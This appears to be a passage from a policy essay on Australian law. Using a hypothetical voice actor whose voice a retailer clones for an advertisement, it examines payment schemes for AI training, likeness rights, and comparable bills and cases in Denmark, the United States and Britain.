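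A payment scheme could affect such a case even if it applied only to future training. Once a tribunal had set a price for using a song, developers would cite that price as the fee the parties would have agreed on earlier. Creators could reply that they once had the right to refuse and would have charged more for giving it up. If the scheme also required anyone accepting a $90 payment to give up all earlier claims, a songwriter with a strong case would do better to decline it, but many people might sign without noticing the condition.

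Copyright owners may have no Australian claim to give up for copying that took place entirely overseas, so even a small payment would be an improvement. Copyright owners in other countries could lose more from a change to the law. The Authors Guild warned its American members in *Australia May Legalize AI Training on Your Books* (2026) that the plan would apply to authors from any country. Under a statutory licence, an American novelist whose book a company copied in Queensland would lose a claim she could bring today.

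Copyright owners also risk losing claims while they wait for the government's bill. They generally have six years to sue, so claims over copying in late 2020 were already expiring when Shine announced its investigation. The time limit keeps running during an investigation and stops for group members when a class action is filed.

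## Rights over face, voice and likeness

Australian law does not give people a general right to control the use of their face or voice. If an advertisement uses an AI clone of someone's voice, that person has to rely on older laws on copyright, passing off, defamation and privacy.

### A cloned voice in an advertisement

Suppose a voice actor in Melbourne narrates audiobooks and radio commercials. Many Australians have heard her, but few could name her. A furniture retailer uploads three minutes of one of her audiobooks to a voice-cloning service and types in an advertising script. The service uses the sample to generate new speech that sounds like her. The retailer runs the advertisement on radio and social media without asking, paying or naming her. She would have charged $2,000 for the job.

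Under the Copyright Act, performers can stop people from recording or broadcasting a live performance without consent, and narrating a book counts as a performance. But the actor agreed to the audiobook recording, and the advertisement doesn't record anything she performed. *The War on Digital Replicas* (2026), an analysis by the law firm CMS, describes the same weakness in British law, where performers' rights depend on a recording and may not cover an entirely new performance in a cloned voice.

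The retailer did copy three minutes of the audiobook, which may have infringed copyright in the recording and in the book. Those rights probably belong to the publisher and the author. A performer can own a share of the copyright in a recording, but narrators often sign that share away. In Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026), John Enser, a lawyer at CMS, says of Britain that a deepfake of an actor's voice has "probably infringed someone's IP rights", but that a film studio or another third party may own them. The publisher might not sue over three minutes of audio, and if it did, the actor would have no claim to the damages.

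### Passing off, consumer law and defamation

Passing off is a claim against a business that trades on someone else's reputation. The actor would have to prove that the public knows her, that the advertisement falsely suggested a connection with her, and that this harmed her.

Australian courts have been fairly generous to entertainers. In *Henderson v Radio Corporation* (1960), two professional ballroom dancers stopped a record company from using their picture on an album cover. The court accepted that the cover implied they recommended the record, and that the company had deprived them of a fee. In 1989 Paul Hogan won a case against a shoe company whose advertisement imitated a scene from *Crocodile Dundee*. But the athlete Gary Honey lost a case over an airline's poster in 1990, because the court did not think viewers would assume he endorsed the airline. A voice actor whom listeners don't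 recognise has a weaker case than Honey did, since they can hardly assume she endorses the product.

The Australian Consumer Law bans misleading conduct in business and false claims that someone has endorsed a product. A voice actor whose voice a retailer cloned for an advertisement would not have to prove separately that she had a reputation, but she would have to show that the advertisement was likely to mislead people and that this caused her to lose money. Listeners may wrongly believe that a human read the script, but that mistake is unlikely to increase sales much. She lost the job because the retailer used a clone instead of hiring her, not because listeners were misled. She would have a better case if an advertising agency had supplied the voice and falsely told the retailer that she had agreed.

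To sue for defamation over a clone of her voice, a professional voice actor would need to show that some listeners recognised her and thought less of her. In most states she would also have to prove serious harm to her reputation. An English amateur golfer won a defamation case in 1931 after a chocolate company drew him in an advertisement, because the advertisement implied that he had betrayed his amateur status by taking money. A professional voice actor can't make that argument, because people expect her to take money for advertisements, but she might have a claim if the clone promoted an illegal casino.

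### Privacy and sexual deepfakes

Since 10 June 2025, Australians have been able to sue for a serious invasion of privacy without proving financial loss. They must have had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and must show that someone deliberately or recklessly intruded on their private life or misused information about them. The court then weighs the public interest in privacy against competing interests such as free expression.

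The retailer acted deliberately, but the actor sells recordings of her voice to the public, so a court may doubt that she expected it to stay private. She could reasonably reply that publishing an audiobook doesn't invite strangers to use her voice to say things she never said. But her main complaint is about a lost fee, and Parliament designed the tort to protect privacy, not income. The tort would be more useful to a woman whose former partner cloned her voice from private messages.

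The laws on sexual deepfakes are stricter and much narrower. Region (2024) reported that a federal bill carried a prison term of six years for sharing digitally altered pornography without the consent of the person it depicts. Parliament passed it that August. The Online Safety Act lets the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, order the removal of intimate images, including fake ones. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) examined a bill with removal notices for fake nudes, cyberbullying and abuse of adults. An inoffensive advertisement, such as one for sofas, does not fall into any of these categories.

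### The My Face, My Rights bill

Senator David Pocock tried to fill the gap a year before the committee reported, when he introduced the Online Safety and Other Legislation Amendment (My Face, My Rights) Bill on 24 November 2025. According to his *New bill to protect identity in deepfake future* (2025), the bill would prohibit the use of AI-generated or digitally altered material that depicts a person's face or voice without their consent. Crivellaro reported for the news agency AAP, in *'I own my face'*, that Pocock wanted to protect people from abuses including scams and disinformation.

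The bill defines deepfake material as realistic images, audio or video that falsely depict an Australian's face, voice or attributes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Online safety and other legislation amendment (My face, My rights) Bill 2025*. To have its ban enforced, a person could complain to the eSafety Commissioner, who could demand removal and issue fines (Kate Chaney, *Victims of AI deepfakes could sue for emotional damages under new bill*, 2025). The person could also sue for a new tort, the wrongful use or disclosure of deepfake material (Dundas Lawyers, *Bill to allow victims of AI deepfakes to sue for emotional damages*).

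The voice actor would be much better off under this bill, because the advertisement is realistic and she would not need to be famous. The retailer could argue that an unnamed voice doesn't depict anyone in particular, but she could point to the audio file it uploaded. Removal powers under the Online Safety Act would help with the social media version of the advertisement but probably not the radio version. If the tort mainly compensated people for distress, it might undervalue the harm to a professional who isn't very upset but has lost $2,000. She could still charge for her consent, since the retailer would need it.

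Digital Policy Alert listed the bill as under deliberation and recorded no step after its introduction. The bill would need government support to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. The committee called for protection against AI likenesses on 24 November 2026, exactly a year after the bill was introduced, but left open whether ministers should adopt Pocock's bill or write their own.

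### Denmark, the United States and Britain

Denmark's plan was one of the models for the Australian debate. In November 2025, Biometric Update's *Australian MP wants to follow Denmark in legislating right* reported that Denmark was likely to amend its copyright law to ban the sharing of deepfakes. The amendment was then still a bill, which would prohibit sharing a realistic digital imitation of anyone's appearance or voice without their consent, whether or not they were a performer.

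Tennessee already has such a law. Its ELVIS Act took effect in July 2024 and added voices to an older state law on names and images. It covers simulated voices as well as recordings of real ones, so the voice actor could sue there over a clone of her voice if listeners could identify her. She could also sue a company that distributed software made primarily to produce unauthorised replicas. A record label with an exclusive contract can sue on its artist's behalf.

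The NO FAKES bill would create a national right in the US over a person's voice and likeness. The version introduced on 20 May 2026 was the fourth in roughly three years, by CMS's count. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved it on 18 June. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the bill would require online platforms to take down replicas that the person portrayed had not licensed. On 30 September its Republican sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass it through the Senate without a formal vote, a procedure any senator can stop, and Ted Cruz, also a Republican, objected, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). In November the head of a large talent agency was still urging Congress to pass it.

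The British government has not yet produced a bill. In March 2026 it promised Parliament that it would hold a consultation on digital replicas in the summer. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* reported that ministers were actively considering a replica or personality right. The summer passed without a consultation. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, chair of the parliamentary culture committee, asked the responsible minister when it would start (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). Inquisitr reported that by 30 November the department was promising to begin before the end of the year.

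Equity, the British performers' union, published an open letter that day asking the government to act immediately. More than 6,000 people signed it, including Judi Dench, Cate Blanchett and Ian McKellen (Bryant, 2026, *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*).

### Who would hold the right, and what it would cover

The voice actor needs a right that doesn't depend on fame. American courts have protected famous voices since at least 1988, when Bette Midler won an appeal against Ford, which had hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her in a car advertisement. But the court limited its ruling to distinctive and widely known voices. AI has weakened the case for that limit. Hiring an impressionist made sense only if the original singer was famous, but a retailer can now cheaply clone any voice that sounds pleasant.

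Under Equity's proposal, according to Inquisitr, anyone could object to an unauthorised replica or a false attribution. Professional performers would also have a property right in their likeness, which they could license for agreed uses and periods. The distinction has a basis, since a retired teacher may want a fake video removed while an actor may want to sell her voice. But a government would have to define "professional", and a student performer with two paid jobs might need protection as much as a star. It would be simpler to give everyone both rights, even if most people never used the property right.

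The definition of a replica matters just as much. The 2025 version of NO FAKES covered highly realistic computer-generated representations that were readily identifiable as a particular person. That definition excludes human impressionists and most cartoons. In *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, the British MP Onwurah proposed a far broader bill to ban unauthorised simulations of a person's appearance or thinking, including models of their personality, values and preferences. Such a ban could cover a shop's prediction of what a customer will buy next. That kind of profiling may deserve regulation, but a law covering both replicas and profiling would be harder to pass and enforce.

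Blended voices are a difficult case even under the narrower definition. A cloning company might blend recordings of five narrators and sell the result as "warm Australian woman, forties". If colleagues who know one of the narrators mistake the blend for her voice, she has a fair complaint. If it only resembles her voice a little, upholding her claim would give her control over a type of voice that thousands of people have. A court could ask whether people familiar with her would recognise the voice as hers, and treat the company's recordings as evidence of its source.

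### Sale, death and damages

If a likeness right were ordinary property, an actor could sell it outright. She might sign it over at 22 to get her first audiobook job and need the publisher's permission to license her own voice at 40. Tennessee lets people transfer the right. The 2025 version of NO FAKES did not allow a living person to sell it. An adult could license it for up to ten years, in a written agreement that described the intended uses reasonably specifically. An Australian law should follow the NO FAKES approach because a person can't replace her voice after selling it, as she could a house.

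Countries also differ on protection after death. The Danish draft protected a likeness for 50 years after death. The ELVIS Act gives heirs ten years of protection, then extends it for as long as they keep using the likeness commercially. Onwurah suggested not requiring consent to use the likenesses of dead people. Families understandably want to stop an advertiser from using the likeness of a parent who died last year. Their claim weakens with time, and a long property right mostly benefits the estates of a few celebrities while somewhat restricting historians and filmmakers. Australia could choose a short fixed term, with a longer one only for commercial uses.

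Damages need to be large enough to make a claim worthwhile. If the actor could recover only her normal $2,000 fee, her legal costs would far exceed it, and the retailer would lose nothing by cloning first and paying only if caught. CMS reported that under NO FAKES an individual would owe US$5,000 for each work containing an unauthorised replica, and a company US$25,000. Online services could owe US$5,000 for each copy or showing, up to US$750,000 for each replica.

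### Takedowns, satire and free expression

Most proposals include a way to remove material quickly, because a lawsuit takes too long to stop an advertisement that runs for a fortnight. Under NO FAKES, the actor would send a notice to the platform, which would take the advertisement down. If the retailer sent a counter-notice, the platform would have to restore the advertisement within 14 days of receiving it, unless the actor sued. Anyone who knowingly made a false counter-notice would owe at least US$25,000. Counter-notices protect people whose satire or journalism a politician wants removed, but a retailer willing to lie could use one to force the actor to choose between an expensive lawsuit and giving up.

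Civil liberties groups think the bill would remove too much lawful speech. CMS reported that a coalition including the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had asked the Judiciary Committee not to approve it in its current form. Senator Cruz, who voted for the bill in committee, later objected that it could apply to satire from sites such as The Onion or the AI videos that President Trump shares. He also cited a losing candidate for mayor of Los Angeles whose campaign videos showed him as Batman and Luke Skywalker. That example seems weak because the candidate presumably agreed to appear in the videos. But opponents will make realistic fakes of politicians without asking, and some of those will be legitimate satire.

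Blackburn replied that the bill targeted scams that would be illegal offline, which doesn't answer the concern about satire. Chris Coons, a Democratic co-sponsor, said the bill had been through hearings, technical advice and committee amendments, but that doesn't show that Congress has solved the problem. The bill does contain exceptions for speech, and the 2026 version added one for nonprofit libraries, archives and educational institutions. But a platform facing payments of up to US$750,000 has good reason to remove a satirical video before checking whether an exception covers it.

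Australia could reduce this risk by applying different rules to different uses. The law could require advertisers and sellers of voice clones to get consent in almost every case, because commercial endorsements contribute little to public debate. News reporting, criticism, satire and artistic works could have broad exceptions, except where someone deliberately presents a fake as genuine. Under these rules, the furniture retailer would need permission, but a comedian who cloned the prime minister's voice for a sketch would not. The existing copyright exceptions for news and satire could serve as a starting point. Any Australian law would also have to respect the freedom of political communication that the High Court finds implied in the Constitution.

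### Overlap with existing law

A new right could also make the law more confusing. In *Reintroduced No FAKES Act Still Needs Revision* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), the law professor Jennifer Rothman described an "identity thicket" of American laws that conflict over who controls a person's name, voice and likeness. She argued that the bill would add another layer because it would leave most state laws in place.

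This objection is stronger in the United States than in Australia, where the law gives voice actors too little protection. But Australia could also end up with confusing, overlapping rights if the Copyright Act gave a film studio rights in an actor's recorded performance, the Privacy Act gave the actor a tort claim, and state laws added something else. Parliament could avoid much of the confusion by stating that owning a recording doesn't include a right to clone the person in it.

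### Old contracts and new clones

A likeness right based on consent would not help an actor who had already consented without realising it. According to additional comments by the Australian Greens, many witnesses at the 2024 Senate inquiry described companies reinterpreting old contracts to justify using recordings for AI. Some of the performers had signed before generative AI existed. Companies used the contracts to claim material for training language models and to create voice prints and likenesses. The Greens thought the main report had failed to address this.

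Much depends on the contract's wording. Suppose the actor's 2015 contract let the publisher use her recordings "in all media now known or later invented". She would have understood this to cover a new kind of audio player or streaming service, but the publisher might argue that a voice clone is also a later invention. Australian courts ask what a reasonable person in the parties' position would have understood when they signed. That test favours the actor, because a new way of delivering a recording is different from a new performance she never gave. The publisher would have a much better argument if the contract permitted "derivative works using the artist's voice".

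Such disputes have already become public abroad. In 2025 the Scottish voice actor Gayanne Potter found that the train company ScotRail was using an AI announcer based on her voice. She had made the recordings in 2021 for a speech technology company, which cited its contract with her. In New York, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued the voice company Lovo, which they said had obtained their recordings through a freelancing site for US$1,200 and US$400 and then sold clones of their voices. A federal judge ruled in July 2025 that the clones did not infringe copyright, but let the actors pursue claims under New York's law on the commercial use of a person's voice. The Melbourne actor has no equivalent law to rely on.

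The Greens recommended regulatory guidance to stop companies from using creative contracts unfairly to acquire a person's likeness or personal attributes. Guidance could discourage some companies, but others could ignore it. Existing law may already offer more protection. Australia bans unfair terms in standard contracts with small businesses, and many freelance performers count as small businesses. Such a performer could ask a court to strike out a broad cloning clause she had no chance to negotiate, though she would need the time and money to bring the case.

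Performers' unions want to make consent more specific and easier to withdraw. The 2023 agreement between Hollywood studios and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA requires studios to describe how they will use a digital replica before an actor agrees to it. In 2025, Inquisitr reported, British actors voted overwhelmingly to refuse digital scans on set. Their union, Equity, then negotiated protections for digital replicas with Pact, the producers' trade body, and Equity's members finished voting on the deal on 30 November 2026. Equity did not win a guarantee that producers would delete replicas, so performers have to trust that studios won't reuse their scans after the agreed production ends.

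Critics of licensable likeness rights fear that such rights could make matters worse by giving companies a clear asset to demand in every contract. An unknown actor who refuses may lose the job to one who agrees. Time limits and specific descriptions in the licence reduce the damage but don't give her more bargaining power. Parliament could go further and ban employers from making a general cloning licence a condition of ordinary work. An audiobook publisher could still offer her a separate fee to clone her voice, but she could refuse and narrate the book herself.

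### How much work performers have lost

There is good evidence that companies clone voices without clear consent, but much less on how many jobs performers have lost as a result. Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers* petition, which carries the text of Equity's letter, says that unauthorised replicas have already undermined performers' livelihoods, but gives no figures. In 2024 the Australian Association of Voice Actors warned that AI clones threatened the work of about 5,000 people, but that figure estimates how many people are at risk and doesn't count jobs already lost.

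Surveys of other creative workers come closer to measuring losses. When Britain's Society of Authors surveyed its members in January 2024, about 800 replied. Among them, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. People who had lost work may have been more likely to reply, and the survey was not about cloned voices. Losses in voice work are also hard to detect, because a retailer that uses a clone doesn't tell the actor it would otherwise have hired. A useful Australian survey would compare performers' bookings and income before and after their regular clients adopted AI voices.

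### Why paying for training would not stop cloning

As Dynamic Business described it, the committee's payment mechanism is for work that trains AI models. The furniture retailer didn't train a model. Many cloning services use a model that a developer has already trained on thousands of hours of other people's speech, and the customer only provides a short sample of the voice to copy. The developer could pay for all its training data without owing the actor anything.

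Even if the developer had trained on her audiobooks, the payment would go first to whoever owned the recordings, probably the publisher. Her share would also be small compared with the work she could lose. The 1% levy in the earlier illustration paid each creator an average of $85 a year, while this one advertisement cost her $2,000. A larger levy would narrow the difference but would not let her refuse to advertise a product she disliked.

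Payment for training could even weaken her position if Parliament drafted the law carelessly. A developer that had paid the statutory fee for her recordings might argue that it had bought the right to use everything its model learned from them, including how she sounds. The law would need to state that a training licence does not permit making or selling a replica of anyone in the material.
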